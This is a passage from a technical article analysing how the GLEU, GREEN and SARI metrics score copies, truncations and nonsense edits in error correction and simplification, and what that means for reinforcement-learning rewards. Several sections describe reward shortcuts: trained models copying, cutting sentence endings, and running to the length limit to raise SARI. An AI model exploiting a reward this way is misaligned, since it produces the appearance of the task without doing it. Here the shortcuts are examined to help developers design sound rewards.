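| Output | Matching n-grams (1 to 4 words) | Subtracted | GLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching correction ("has") | 20, 19, 18, 17 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.000 |
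| Valid but unmatched correction ("had") | 19, 17, 15, 13 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.858 |
| Copy ("have") | 19, 17, 15, 13 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.708 |
| Freer correction | 18, 15, 12, 9 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.708 |
| Misplaced edit ("have", "arrive") | 18, 15, 12, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.541 |

Only the two outputs that still contain "have" score lower than they did under BLEU. This breaks both of BLEU's ties, so "had" now scores higher than the copy, and the freer correction scores higher than the misplaced edit. A careful human grader would probably rank the first four outputs in the original example the same way, except that the grader would have no reason to prefer "has" to "had". The freer correction's score is still too low, because it is no higher than the copy's.

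When the source has no errors and the reference leaves it unchanged, GLEU subtracts nothing and a copy scores 1. A flat penalty on resemblance to the source would lower the score of that copy, even though it is correct.

The size of the penalty depends on the length of the sentence. For a sentence of *L* tokens with one wrong word at least three tokens from either end, the copy scores

$$\text{GLEU}_{\text{copy}} = \left(\frac{(L-5)(L-8)(L-11)}{L(L-1)(L-3)}\right)^{1/4}$$

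if *L* is at least 11. This gives 0.39 for 12 tokens, 0.58 for 15, 0.71 for 20 and 0.87 for 40. Chollampatt and Ng report the same value, 0.392, for a copy of the 12-token sentence "The weekly quizzes in this course makes it challenging and fun." At 11 tokens or fewer the copy scores zero, because no four-word matches remain after the subtraction. (The official code can replace such zeros with ones when it scores single sentences, which would give a 10-token copy about 0.35.) BLEU gives the copies of 12 and 40 tokens 0.73 and 0.93, so GLEU makes a large difference in short sentences and a small one in long ones.

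A copy can therefore still score close to a real system. On the CoNLL-2014 test set, Koyama and colleagues measured a GLEU score of 56.34 for the unedited source, on a scale of 0 to 100. The system that Grundkiewicz and colleagues' judges liked best scored 58.08, and the one they liked least scored 55.08. When Koyama and colleagues counted runs of characters instead of words, the source scored 81.75 and the best system scored 81.68. Anyone who adapts GLEU to characters, for instance for a language without spaces between words, should check whether the unedited source again outscores the best system.

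### When attempting a correction pays

Under BLEU, the ten valid attempts at the example sentence averaged 0.840, which was lower than the copy's score. GLEU leaves their average unchanged because none of them contains the error, but it lowers the copy's score to 0.708, so attempting a correction now scores well above copying on average.

Relative to the copy, a matching correction now gains 0.292, an unmatched replacement of the incorrect word gains 0.150, the freer correction scores the same, and the misplaced edit loses 0.167. A model can therefore gain much more than before by changing the incorrect word, and lose slightly more by changing a correct one.

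GLEU also shifts the break-even point that follows from Choshen and Abend's condition. For a single suspect word in a 20-token sentence, the only score that changes is that of a copy with a real error in it, which falls from 0.858 to 0.708. The expected gain from editing is then

$$0.142 \times \big(p_{\text{correct}}\, p_{\text{coverage}} - (1 - p_{\text{detect}})\big) + 0.150 \times p_{\text{detect}}.$$

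The first term is the expected gain under BLEU. GLEU adds the second term, which comes from removing a word that the reference doesn't contain. In the earlier example with 30% coverage, the expected gain is −0.003 under BLEU and +0.117 under GLEU.

The new term doesn't depend on coverage or on the quality of the replacement. A shortage of references therefore no longer discourages a model from changing a word that is probably wrong. Once the chance of an error exceeds about 49%, replacing the word has a higher expected score than leaving it alone, even if the replacement has no chance of matching a reference.

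Under group-relative training, GLEU's change to the ranking of outputs matters more than the size of their scores. In a GRPO group containing the copy, "has", "had" and the misplaced edit, BLEU gives the copy and "had" the same advantage, +0.02. GLEU gives the copy −0.40 and "had" +0.48. In a group of three copies and one "had", BLEU gives no training signal, while GLEU gives "had" an advantage of +1.73 and each copy −0.58. If the fourth output is the freer correction instead, GLEU gives no signal, which is still better than the −1.73 that BLEU gives the correction.

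### Several references

Unlike BLEU, GLEU uses one reference at a time. The program picks a random reference for each sentence in a test set and computes the score for the whole set. It does this 500 times and reports the mean. A reward needs scores for single sentences, and for these, gec-metrics' *Source code for gec_metrics.metrics.gleu* skips the sampling and averages the scores against all the references.

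Suppose a second annotator corrected the example sentence with "had" instead of "has". Then the "has" and "had" corrections would each score 1 against one reference and 0.858 against the other, for an average of 0.929. The copy would score 0.708 against both. Neither correction could average 1 any more, but both would still score well above the copy.

Klinger, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Framework for Fluency-based Multi-Reference Evaluation in Grammatical Error Correction*, compare this averaging with other methods, such as taking the best score against any single reference or pooling the n-grams of all references. They show that adding a reference can lower the average score but never the best score. They also had the language model DeepSeek-V3 correct essays in several languages. Its corrections of Ukrainian essays received a GLEU score of 0.612 with averaging, 0.649 with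 the best reference and 0.693 with pooling.

Taking the best score would give 1 to both valid corrections, "has" and "had", but it can also give 1 to a copy of the input. This happens if one annotator overlooks the error and leaves the sentence unchanged, because the copy then matches that reference perfectly. Pooling has the same effect, because the pool then contains every n-gram of the source. Averaging would give the copy 0.854 and "has" 0.929, so the correction would still score higher.

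### Software that weakens or omits the penalty

Not all GLEU implementations compute the formula above. According to a comment in gec-metrics, the official code ignores how often an n-gram occurs when it calculates the penalty, so it does not penalize any n-gram that appears in the reference. This matters when the error is a repeated word. If the source has "read the the report" and the reference has "read the report", the formula subtracts one for the extra "the", but the official code does not. The official code still penalizes the two-word sequence "the the", which is not in the reference. Gec-metrics includes both versions.

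A more serious fault affects a Python 3 version that venkatasg published as *gleu.py* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The lines that should load the source sentences are disabled, and the program loads the references instead. No n-gram can then be in the "source" but not in the reference, so the penalty is always zero and a copy gets the same score as under BLEU. The `sentence_gleu` function in NLTK, a widely used Python library, computes Google BLEU, a different metric that doesn't use the source. A user can detect either mistake by scoring the unchanged example sentence against its one reference, which should give about 0.708.

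## Where the GLEU penalty falls short

GLEU still gives a copy 0.708 in the example and, rightly, 1 when the source needed no change. If half the sentences in a training set are already correct and the other half resemble the example, a model that never changes anything averages 0.854. This high average does not by itself favor copying under GRPO, but it makes a training curve hard to interpret. If outputs above a fixed score such as 0.7 count as successes, the copy in the example also counts as one.

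### Removing an error without correcting it

GLEU subtracts nothing once a model has replaced the faulty word, whatever the replacement is. "Our manager banana decided" therefore scores 0.858, the same as the valid "our manager had decided", and GRPO would reinforce it just as strongly.

A language model will rarely write "banana" in place of "have". A more likely error is "Our manager never decided", which is fluent and grammatical but reverses the meaning, and it also scores 0.858. Most readers would prefer the uncorrected "have", a small error in a sentence they can understand.

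An output can also score higher than the copy by deleting the error instead of correcting it. Suppose the sentence already contains "has" and its only mistake is a lowercase "friday". The copy scores 0.744. An output that drops the deadline and ends at "must reach his desk ." scores 0.796, because the brevity penalty lowers its score less than the uncorrected letter lowers the copy's.

More references would not solve this. They can raise the score of "had" if an annotator writes it, but every replacement that no annotator wrote still gets the same score, whether it is valid or absurd. Telling valid replacements from absurd ones takes a separate check of grammar and meaning.

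### Missing words

The penalty is smaller when the source is missing a word than when it has a wrong one. If the source has "must reach desk" where the reference has "must reach his desk", every word in the copy is also in the reference, so GLEU subtracts nothing from the single-word count. It subtracts only the runs that span the gap, which are one run of two words, two of three words and three of four words. For a wrong word, GLEU subtracts one single word, two runs of two words, three of three words and four of four words. The table compares copies of sentences with one error each, scored against the usual 20-token reference.

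| Error in the source | BLEU of the copy | GLEU of the copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong word ("manager have decided") | 0.858 | 0.708 |
| Surplus word ("must to reach") | 0.866 | 0.724 |
| Missing word ("must reach desk") | 0.861 | 0.766 |
| Missing final full stop | 0.949 | 0.949 |

In the last row, GLEU does not penalize copying. The source is missing only the full stop, so every run of words in it also occurs in the reference. The copy loses just 0.051, for being one token short.

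This makes a model less ready to insert words than to replace them. Inserting a word that doesn't match the reference gains 0.092 if a word was missing there and loses 0.134 if the sentence was already complete. A model that can't match the annotator's word should therefore insert one only when the probability that something is missing is at least 59%, compared with 49% for replacing a suspect word. Learners whose first language has no articles often leave them out in English, so the difference affects a common error.

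### Short sentences and sentences with several errors

In a short sentence, the penalty can exceed the number of matches. "The new manager have read every report ." has eight tokens and five four-token runs. One run matches the reference, and the other four contain "have" and are subtracted, so the numerator is 1 − 4 = −3. GLEU takes the logarithm of each precision, and a negative number has no real logarithm.

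Programs handle zero and negative precisions differently. gec-metrics returns a score of zero if any of the four precisions is zero or negative. According to a comment in its code, the official program sets negative numerators to zero, and Qiu and colleagues' version of the formula does the same. The official smoothing option, which replaces zeros with ones, is off by default in Hugging Face's *gleu.py*. The eight-token copy scores zero without smoothing and 0.32 with it.

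A zero for this copy does little harm, since "had" gets 0.5 and "has" gets 1. But zeros also occur in longer sentences with several errors, where they remove the reward for partial progress. The next table gives the scores of a 20-token output as the number of uncorrected wrong words grows, with the errors at least four tokens apart and away from the edges.

| Errors left in | BLEU | GLEU without smoothing | GLEU with smoothing |
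| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.858 | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| 2 | 0.708 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 3 | 0.541 | 0 | 0.170 |
| 4 | 0.309 | 0 | 0.133 |

Each uncorrected error counts twice in GLEU, so two errors lower the score as much as four do under BLEU. Suppose the source has four errors and a group consists of two copies of the source and two outputs that each fix one error. Without smoothing, all four outputs score zero, and the group gives GRPO no training signal. With smoothing, the partial corrections get an advantage of +1 and the copies get −1. A GLEU reward for single sentences should therefore use smoothing, which has to be added if the library doesn't offer it.

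The programs can also give different scores for a whole test set. The official code applies its floor to each sentence before it adds up the counts. The main GLEU class in gec-metrics adds them up first, so a negative count from one sentence cancels matches from another.

### Valid corrections that no reference contains

GLEU gave the freer correction the same score as the copy, but a correction that changes a little more scores lower. For example, "After the long meeting , our manager decided that all reports must be on his desk by Friday noon ." repairs the error and keeps the meaning but scores only 0.419. In a group with three copies, GRPO would discourage this correction as strongly as it did the freer correction under BLEU.

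One reference that matches the freer style can reverse this. Suppose three annotators wrote "has" and a fourth wrote the earlier freer correction, with "decided" and "must be on his desk". Averaged over the four references, the freer correction scores 0.781 and the copy 0.608, though the minimal correction still scores highest, at 0.885. Klinger and colleagues warn that simple averaging can undervalue rare but valid corrections in this way.

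People correct sentences for fluency in very different ways. *JFLEG* (2017) presents a corpus with four human fluency corrections for each sentence. Scoring each correction against the other three gave an average GLEU of 55.3 out of 100, so a model that corrected as well as these annotators would still get a mediocre score.

Language models often make valid corrections that differ from the reference. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (Labib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,730 corrections in which a fine-tuned GPT-4o had departed from the reference. Two other language models compared each correction with the reference, and two human evaluators settled the 36% of cases on which the models disagreed. They judged GPT-4o's version better in 35.6% of cases, equally valid in 38.2%, and worse in 26.2%. The exact shares are uncertain because most of the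 judgments came from language models alone, which agreed with human experts 82% of the time.

The same study shows that the choice of metric can change how systems compare. On a set of learner and native-speaker essays, DeepSeek-V3 without fine-tuning scored 0.768 on GLEU, about the same as GECToR, an older system that predicts edits word by word, at 0.769. The fine-tuned GPT-4o scored 0.840. On IMPARA, a trained metric that uses no reference, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.775, almost level with the fine-tuned GPT-4o at 0.777 and well ahead of GECToR at 0.706. IMPARA has its own biases. Labib and colleagues think it favors small edits, but that would give DeepSeek-V3 no obvious advantage. More likely, DeepSeek-V3 lost points on GLEU for corrections that the annotators had not thought of.

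Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024) tested this in *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* using SEEDA, a set of human judgments they created. Three native English speakers compared 15 versions of learners' sentences: the unedited input, the outputs of 12 neural systems, a set of minimal human corrections and a set of fluent ones. They ranked the fluent human corrections first and GPT-3.5, which also rewrites freely, second. They ranked the minimal human corrections fifth when judging whole sentences.

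GLEU's scores had a correlation of 0.847 with the judges' scores when the unedited input and the two sets of fluent rewrites were excluded. Adding the rewrites, which the judges liked best, reduced it to −0.039. Goto and colleagues found a similar drop with their own software, from 0.886 to 0.155. Ryu and colleagues' results are again the exception, with GLEU's correlation rising from 0.243 to 0.542 when the rewrites are added.

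Extra references only partly restored the correlation, which had fallen to −0.039. It rose to 0.236 with 11 more sets of minimal corrections and to 0.275 with three further sets of fluent corrections. Kobayashi and colleagues also measured how often GLEU gave the higher score to the sentence that a judge preferred. Across all 15 versions, the rate rose from 63.9% to 68.5% with the minimal corrections, and the fluent ones did not raise it further.

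### Is GLEU too harsh on unedited text?

The opposite complaint is that GLEU penalizes unchanged text too heavily, because it ranked the unedited source six places lower than the 2015 judges did. SEEDA weakens this complaint, because its judges ranked the unedited input last of 15, with a score of −0.992 compared with −0.300 for the next lowest entry. The judgments probably differ because the source was compared with different systems. Most of the 2014 systems ranked below the source, so a system could do well by leaving text alone, whereas every neural system in SEEDA improved on its input. Zhan and colleagues note that later work also found problems with the judgments of Grundkiewicz and colleagues, the older set that agreed with GLEU's low ranking of the source. SEEDA is the better guide for training a current model.

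Unedited text can also make a metric look better than it is. Adding the unedited input as an entry to SEEDA's basic set of 12 raised GLEU's correlation with the judges from 0.847 to 0.957. A single entry that both the judges and the metric score far below the others can produce a high correlation, even if the metric is poor at telling the others apart. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore leave the unedited input out of their standard comparison.

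The complaint does hold for individual sentences in which the annotator made an optional change. Suppose the source already uses "has" and contains no error, but the annotator changed "must reach his desk" to "must be on his desk". A copy of this source scores 0.673, which is lower than the 0.708 for a copy with an agreement error scored against a minimal reference. References written for fluency contain many such changes, so a model trained on them with GLEU learns to rewrite acceptable text. For a product meant to make light corrections, minimal references are the safer choice.

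### A different count of the same n-grams

Koyama and colleagues proposed GREEN as a replacement for GLEU in their 2024 paper on n-gram F-scores. GREEN classifies n-grams more fully than GLEU does, placing each in one of seven groups depending on which of the three texts contain it. Goto and colleagues use this grouping in gec-metrics to compute both GLEU and GREEN.

| Group | Source | Output | Reference | Effect in GLEU | Effect in GREEN |
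| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True keep | yes | yes | yes | credit | credit |
| True insert | no | yes | yes | credit | credit |
| True delete | yes | no | no | none | credit |
| Over-insert | no | yes | no | lowers precision | lowers precision |
| Over-delete | yes | no | yes | none | lowers precision |
| Under-delete | yes | yes | no | subtracted | lowers recall |
| Under-insert | no | no | yes | none | lowers recall |

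Three of the seven groups have no direct effect on GLEU. It gives no credit for removing an error, and dropped or missing words affect the score only through the brevity penalty, which depends on length alone. GREEN counts all seven groups. It computes a precision and a recall for each n-gram length, takes the geometric mean of each over the four lengths, and combines the two means in an F-score. The version in gec-metrics gives recall more weight than precision. GREEN's numerators cannot become negative because nothing is subtracted from them, and the eight-token copy scores 0.41 without smoothing.

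| Output | GLEU | GREEN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching correction ("has") | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Valid but unmatched correction ("had") | 0.858 | 0.879 |
| Nonsense replacement ("banana") | 0.858 | 0.879 |
| Freer correction | 0.708 | 0.814 |
| Copy ("have") | 0.708 | 0.793 |
| Misplaced edit ("have", "arrive") | 0.541 | 0.708 |
| Longer rewrite ("all reports", "by Friday") | 0.419 | 0.656 |

The freer correction now scores slightly higher than the copy, but the longer rewrite still scores lower. "Banana" still scores the same as "had", and a copy with a missing word (0.826) still scores higher than one with a wrong word.

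The evidence for using GREEN as a reward is poor. In Goto and colleagues' tests on SEEDA without the rewrites, GREEN ranked whole systems slightly better than GLEU, with correlations of 0.925 and 0.932 against 0.886 and 0.912 for the two types of judgment. But in comparisons of two outputs for the same sentence, GREEN agreed with the judges only 60.0% and 57.4% of the time, against about 67% for GLEU on both types. Ryu and colleagues also find GLEU ahead on single sentences, by about six percentage points. Training depends on comparisons within a sentence, so GLEU is a better choice than GREEN.

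### Ranking systems and rewarding single outputs

Much of this criticism is unfair to GLEU when it is used as its designers intended. Napoles and colleagues built it to rank correction systems over a whole test set. They add up n-gram counts from all the sentences before taking any logarithm, so one short sentence cannot reduce the score to zero. They also scored systems that had not been trained on GLEU. Such a system has not learned to exploit GLEU by replacing an error with nonsense or deleting the end of a sentence, so it hardly matters that GLEU would reward those changes.

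GLEU loses both protections when it is used as a reward, because it then scores one output at a time and the model changes in whatever way raises the score. Researchers have used GLEU this way since at least 2017, when Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme trained a corrector on sentence-level GLEU in *Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning*. The defense also doesn't cover GLEU's treatment of fluent rewrites, which distorted even its rankings of whole systems in SEEDA.

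An experiment on how to combine scores suggests that GLEU owes part of its accuracy to pooling. SEEDA's human ranking comes from many comparisons of two outputs for the same sentence, which the rating algorithm TrueSkill turns into a score for each system. In *Rethinking Evaluation Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2025) applied the same method to automatic metrics, using each metric only to decide which of two outputs was better and TrueSkill to compute the system scores. Most metrics then agreed better with the human judges. ERRANT's agreement, for instance, rose from 0.545 to 0.763 on the sentence-level judgments. GLEU's fell from 0.886 to 0.863, and from 0.155 to 0.017 with the fluent rewrites included.

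GLEU also has trouble when the candidates are close in quality. Kobayashi and colleagues sorted SEEDA's 12 basic entries by human rank and tested the metrics on four adjacent entries at a time. GLEU's correlation with the human rankings was often near zero or negative. People find such comparisons hard too. The judges' agreement on whole sentences was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

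The candidates in a training group are usually similar, because one model wrote them all. If that model tends to rewrite, the closest evidence is Ryu and colleagues' test on pairs of outputs from two rewriting systems. GLEU matched the human preference in 40.9% and 41.9% of these pairs, depending on the type of judgment. This doesn't necessarily mean it did worse than chance, because every metric had a lower rate in this test than in the study's main results. But GLEU matched 51.6% and 54.4% when both systems were traditional, and the researchers' own trained judge, which needs no reference, matched about 58% on the pairs of rewrites.

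## Text simplification: SARI and the shortened copy

In text simplification, an unchanged sentence can get a much higher BLEU score than a human simplification. *MUSS* (2020), a paper on a simplification system from Facebook AI Research and Inria, reports both scores on the validation sets of two English datasets, and only the copy's score on a third. The human score is the average from scoring each reference simplification against the others for the same sentence.

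| Dataset | References per sentence | Length relative to the source (rough estimate) | BLEU of a copy | BLEU of a human simplification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TurkCorpus | 8 | 95% | 99.27 | 77.21 |
| ASSET | 10 | 80% | 94.44 | 72.67 |
| Newsela | 1 | 40% | 20.69 | not available |

The copy's score depends on how far the references depart from the source. TurkCorpus annotators replaced difficult words and idioms but were told not to delete content or split sentences. For *ASSET*, Alva-Manchego, Martin and colleagues (2020) gave the same Wikipedia sentences to crowdworkers who could also split, reorder and delete. In the test sets, 16.3% of the TurkCorpus references are identical to the source, compared with 0.4% in ASSET. Newsela consists of news articles that professional editors rewrote for children at four levels of difficulty, so its references differ much more from the originals.

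Having more references also raises a copy's score. When ten people simplify a sentence, at least one usually keeps any given phrase, so a copy scores 94.44 on ASSET even though annotators hardly ever left a sentence unchanged.

Ryan, Naous and Xu (2023), in *Revisiting non-English Text Simplification*, measured the BLEU scores of copies on 27 datasets in 12 languages. Scores ranged from 7.29 on German news to 95.23 on Italian Wikipedia edits. On a different selection of Newsela's English sentence pairs from the one in the table, a copy scored 68.71, more than three times the table's figure. Because copy scores can vary widely even between selections from the same dataset, a developer has to measure the score on the actual training pairs.

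*BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification* (2018) reports that BLEU often correlates negatively with simplicity when a simplification splits a long sentence into shorter ones.

### How SARI scores a copy

Wei Xu and colleagues introduced SARI (system output against references and against the input sentence) in 2016 to measure simplification more directly. Like GLEU, SARI uses the source, but it does not penalize leftover text. It separately scores the n-grams that the output keeps, adds and deletes, then averages the three scores.

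For n-grams of one length, let *S*, *O* and *R* be the sets of n-grams in the source, output and reference. With one reference and no repeated n-grams, the precision (*P*) and recall (*Q*) of the operations are

$$P_{\text{keep}} = \frac{|S \cap O \cap R|}{|S \cap O|}, \qquad Q_{\text{keep}} = \frac{|S \cap O \cap R|}{|S \cap R|},$$

$$P_{\text{add}} = \frac{|(O \cap R) \setminus S|}{|O \setminus S|}, \qquad Q_{\text{add}} = \frac{|(O \cap R) \setminus S|}{|R \setminus S|}, \qquad P_{\text{del}} = \frac{|S \setminus (O \cup R)|}{|S \setminus O|}.$$

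Keeping and adding each get an F-score, $F = 2PQ/(P+Q)$. Deletion gets only its precision, the share of the deleted n-grams that the reference also lacks. The whole metric is

$$\text{SARI} = \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\left(F_{\text{keep},n} + F_{\text{add},n} + P_{\text{del},n}\right).$$

With several references, a kept n-gram earns precision credit in proportion to the share of references that keep it, and a deleted n-gram in proportion to the share that drop it. An added n-gram gets full credit if any reference contains it.

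A copy adds nothing and deletes nothing. The program that Xu published as *SARI* gives an operation zero when there is nothing to count, so a copy can earn only the keep term. Its keep recall is 1 and its keep precision is the share of the source's n-grams that the reference retains. This gives

$$\text{SARI}_{\text{copy}} = \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\frac{2\,|S_n \cap R_n|}{|S_n| + |S_n \cap R_n|} \le \frac{1}{3}.$$

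A copy can score at most one third even when the reference is identical to the source and copying is correct. This does no harm under GRPO, because no other output can score higher in that case, but it lowers the average score of a model that rightly leaves simple sentences alone.

The *MUSS* validation scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100. The shortened copy keeps only the first 80% of the words in the source.

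| Dataset | SARI of a copy | SARI of a shortened copy | SARI of a human simplification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TurkCorpus | 26.96 | 32.90 | 40.66 |
| ASSET | 22.53 | 29.95 | 45.22 |
| Newsela | 12.00 | 24.64 | not available |

SARI scores an unchanged copy of the input well below the human simplifications, whereas BLEU did not. But a program that cuts off the end of every sentence, regardless of content, closes 43% of the gap between the copy's score and the human score on TurkCorpus, and 33% on ASSET. On Newsela, it scores twice as high as the copy.

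### Why cutting off the end works

Consider this 20-token source:

> The committee subsequently ratified an agreement that limits fishing in coastal waters near both countries during spring and summer .

The reference is "The committee then approved an agreement that limits fishing near both countries ." Without its last four tokens, the source breaks off at "near both countries during". The table compares this shortened copy with the full copy and with two outputs that replace only "subsequently ratified". The last column scores deletion by F-score instead of precision.

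| Output | Keep | Delete | Add | SARI | SARI with deletion F-score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy | 0.456 | 0 | 0 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| Copy without the full stop | 0.457 | 0.750 | 0 | 0.402 | 0.187 |
| Last four tokens cut | 0.522 | 0.938 | 0 | 0.487 | 0.326 |
| "later accepted" | 0.520 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.507 | 0.309 |
| "then approved" | 0.520 | 1.000 | 0.786 | 0.769 | 0.571 |

Cutting the end mainly raises the delete term. The reference omits "spring", "and" and "summer", so three of the four deleted words earn credit, as do all the longer n-grams deleted with them. The keep term also rises, because fewer of the remaining n-grams are missing from the reference. The add term stays at zero, so a shortened copy cannot score above two thirds of the maximum. Ryan and colleagues, who also cut the last 20% of words, attribute the high scores to this balance between keeping and deleting.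 The cut raised SARI on 25 of their 27 datasets. On Newsela's Spanish news, the shortened copy scored 31.64, while a language model they had fine-tuned on that dataset scored 29.89.

Cutting the ending raises SARI only if the references also drop or rephrase some of it. If the reference in the example had replaced "subsequently ratified" with "then approved" and kept everything else, the full copy would score 0.300 and the shortened copy 0.250. TurkCorpus annotators were not supposed to delete content, so the gain there is the smallest of the three.

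The delete term is easy to satisfy because it uses precision, which doesn't depend on how much the output deletes. Leaving out the full stop raises the copy's score from 0.152 to 0.402. Deleting the full stop adds nothing to the score on its own, since the reference has one too, but it also removes the longer runs ending in "summer .", none of which are in the reference. An F-score nearly removes this loophole, because it also counts how many of the reference's deletions the output made. It still leaves an incentive to cut, and it ranks the broken sentence above "later accepted", a real simplification that uses different synonyms from the reference.

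A readability formula would not detect the broken sentence either. The Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level uses sentence and word length to estimate the school grade needed to read a text. On TurkCorpus, *MUSS* reports grades of 9.49 for the copies, 8.31 for the human simplifications and 7.40 for the shortened copies, so the shortened copies appear easiest to read.

### Three programs called SARI

SARI implementations differ in how they score deletion. Xu's Python program uses precision, as the 2016 paper prescribes. *EASSE* (Alva-Manchego, Scarton and colleagues, 2019), a widely used evaluation package, follows an older Java version that computes an F-score for all three operations over a whole test set. The *MUSS* figures come from *EASSE*.

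A third version, from Hugging Face, defines 0/0 as 1 instead of 0. Hugging Face says it does this so that outputs that match a target exactly score higher. A copy now scores 1 when the reference is identical to the source. But every other copy also gets full marks for deletion, because it deletes nothing and its deletion precision is therefore 0/0. The copy in the example rises from 0.152 to 0.485, while the other outputs in the table keep their scores. This is a serious problem for training, because a valid simplification can now score lower than the copy. "The panel later accepted an agreement", with the rest of the sentence unchanged, scores 0.449 because the reference keeps the word "committee".

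The example that comes with Xu's program shows the same effect with three references. A copy of the source, "About 95 species are currently accepted .", scores 0.219 in the original program and 0.552 in Hugging Face's. The nonsense sample output "About 95 you now get in ." scores about 0.27 in both. The original therefore ranks nonsense above an unchanged, readable sentence, and Hugging Face's version corrects this but gives a large reward for doing nothing. Before using any SARI library as a reward, a developer should score a few unchanged copies of sentences that needed changes. If the copies score above one third, the library treats the absence of deletions as a success.

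### Do the scores agree with readers?

Alva-Manchego, Martin and colleagues took 100 sentences simplified by a mix of automatic systems and collected 15 ratings of each for fluency, preservation of meaning and simplicity. They then correlated the ratings with sentence-level scores.

| Metric | References | Fluency | Meaning | Simplicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | ASSET | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
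| BLEU | TurkCorpus | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| SARI | ASSET | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| SARI | TurkCorpus | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

SARI was built to measure simplicity, but it predicted simplicity no better than BLEU did, and it was much worse at predicting the other two qualities. BLEU predicted meaning well partly because systems that change little tend to score well on both BLEU and meaning. The raters' scores for meaning had a correlation of −0.67 with the share of words that a system deleted.

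Xu and colleagues had found that SARI agreed well with human judgments of simplicity. Alva-Manchego and colleagues attribute the difference to what each study asked its judges. The earlier judges counted how many of the changed words and phrases were good simplifications, which suits a metric that counts changed n-grams, while the later ones said whether the whole sentence was easier to understand.

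Even the weak correlations may overstate what the metrics measure. Scialom, Martin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Rethinking Automatic Evaluation in Sentence Simplification* that the three ratings rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.86 between fluency and simplicity for system outputs. A metric that detected only broken sentences would therefore seem to measure simplicity too. To reduce this effect, they collected ratings of simplifications written by people, which are mostly fluent. On these, neither BLEU nor SARI correlated significantly with any of the three qualities, and SARI's correlation with simplicity was 0.10. This result is more relevant to training current language models, whose outputs are also mostly fluent. SARI is still widely used, and *Translate or Simplify First* (2026) notes that surveys recommend combining it with other measures.

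### Training on SARI

*Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Lapata, 2017) used SARI as a reward because ordinary training had led the model to copy. In the paper's data, 73% of the words in Newsela's simplifications came from the source, as did 83% of those in the Wikipedia datasets. A model trained to reproduce these simplifications often repeated the source or made only trivial changes.

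The DRESS system added three weighted rewards. The first, with a weight of 1, was for simplicity. The second, with a weight of 0.25, compared numerical representations of the source and the output to check that their meanings were similar, so a copy of the source gets the maximum. The third, with a weight of 0.5, measured fluency with a language model trained on simple sentences.

The simplicity reward combined SARI with a reverse SARI, in which the output and the reference are swapped. Zhang and Lapata added the reverse score because they had only one, often noisy, reference per sentence, and they gave it 90% of the weight. By the definitions above, the swap leaves the keep and add scores unchanged and turns deletion precision into deletion recall, the share of the reference's deletions that the output also made. If their program scored deletion by precision, as Xu's does, a copy that omits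 only the full stop no longer scores well, because its score falls from 0.402 to 0.171 in reverse. It also means most of the deletion reward went to outputs that deleted a lot.

The model learned to do this. The table gives per-sentence averages on the Newsela test set, with edits counted from source to output.

| Output | Length in tokens | Deletions | Substitutions | Insertions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
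| Same model before reinforcement learning | 17.0 | 5.96 | 1.69 | 0.13 |
| DRESS | 14.2 | 8.53 | 1.37 | 0.07 |
| Human reference | 12.7 | 10.26 | 3.44 | 0.40 |

Reinforcement learning moved deletions closer to the human level but substitutions and insertions further from it, while SARI rose from 24.12 to 27.37. The deletions were more sensible than arbitrary cuts, since human raters scored DRESS higher than the earlier model on simplicity (3.10 against 2.56 out of 5) and about the same on meaning (2.94 against 2.99). Still, most of the model's improvement came from shortening copied text better.

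Alva-Manchego and colleagues used EASSE to analyze published outputs on TurkCorpus and found that DRESS-Ls, a variant with an extra component for choosing simpler words, still left 26% of the sentences unchanged. None of the four other systems they tested exceeded 11%. DRESS-Ls deleted 26% of the source words on average, so the sentences it did change must have lost about 35% of theirs. New words made up only 4% of its output, so it mostly copied or shortened sentences. These figures don't show whether reinforcement learning made copying more or less common, because the analysis did not include the model before that stage.

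Filtering the training data can reduce copying before any reward is applied. *MUSS* trained a model on paraphrases mined from the web, after removing pairs that were nearly identical or in which one text contained the other. Compared with the same kind of model trained on ordinary Wikipedia simplifications, SARI on the ASSET validation set rose from 33.87 to 38.88 and BLEU fell from 90.21 to 61.80. Most of the SARI gain came from its deletion component, which was 20 points higher. The two datasets also differed in other ways, so the filter may not explain the whole change.

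### Recent rewards

Researchers still use SARI as a reward for large language models. Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues, whose 0.5 deduction for exact copies was described earlier, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on SARI. In Xu's version of the metric, a copy cannot score more than one third, so the deduction reduces every penalized copy to zero, the lowest reward they allow.

They also ran into a shortcut at the other end of the sentence. Their model often failed to stop and kept writing until it reached the length limit, and these outputs frequently scored higher on SARI than the same outputs cut to a sensible length. The surplus text increased the chance of matching n-grams that the reference had added or kept, which outweighed any loss on deletion. The researchers therefore multiplied the reward by a penalty for outputs more than five words longer than the reference:

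$$\exp\left(-4\cdot\frac{\text{output length} - \text{reference length}}{\text{reference length}}\right).$$

If the reference has 20 words, an output of 30 words keeps only 14% of its reward. During training, the share of outputs that triggered this penalty fell from almost half to between 0 and 5%. After training on English data, the model's SARI rose from 47.75 to 50.41 on a Catalan translation of ASSET, and from 43.31 to 44.50 on 304 Catalan sentences with expert simplifications.

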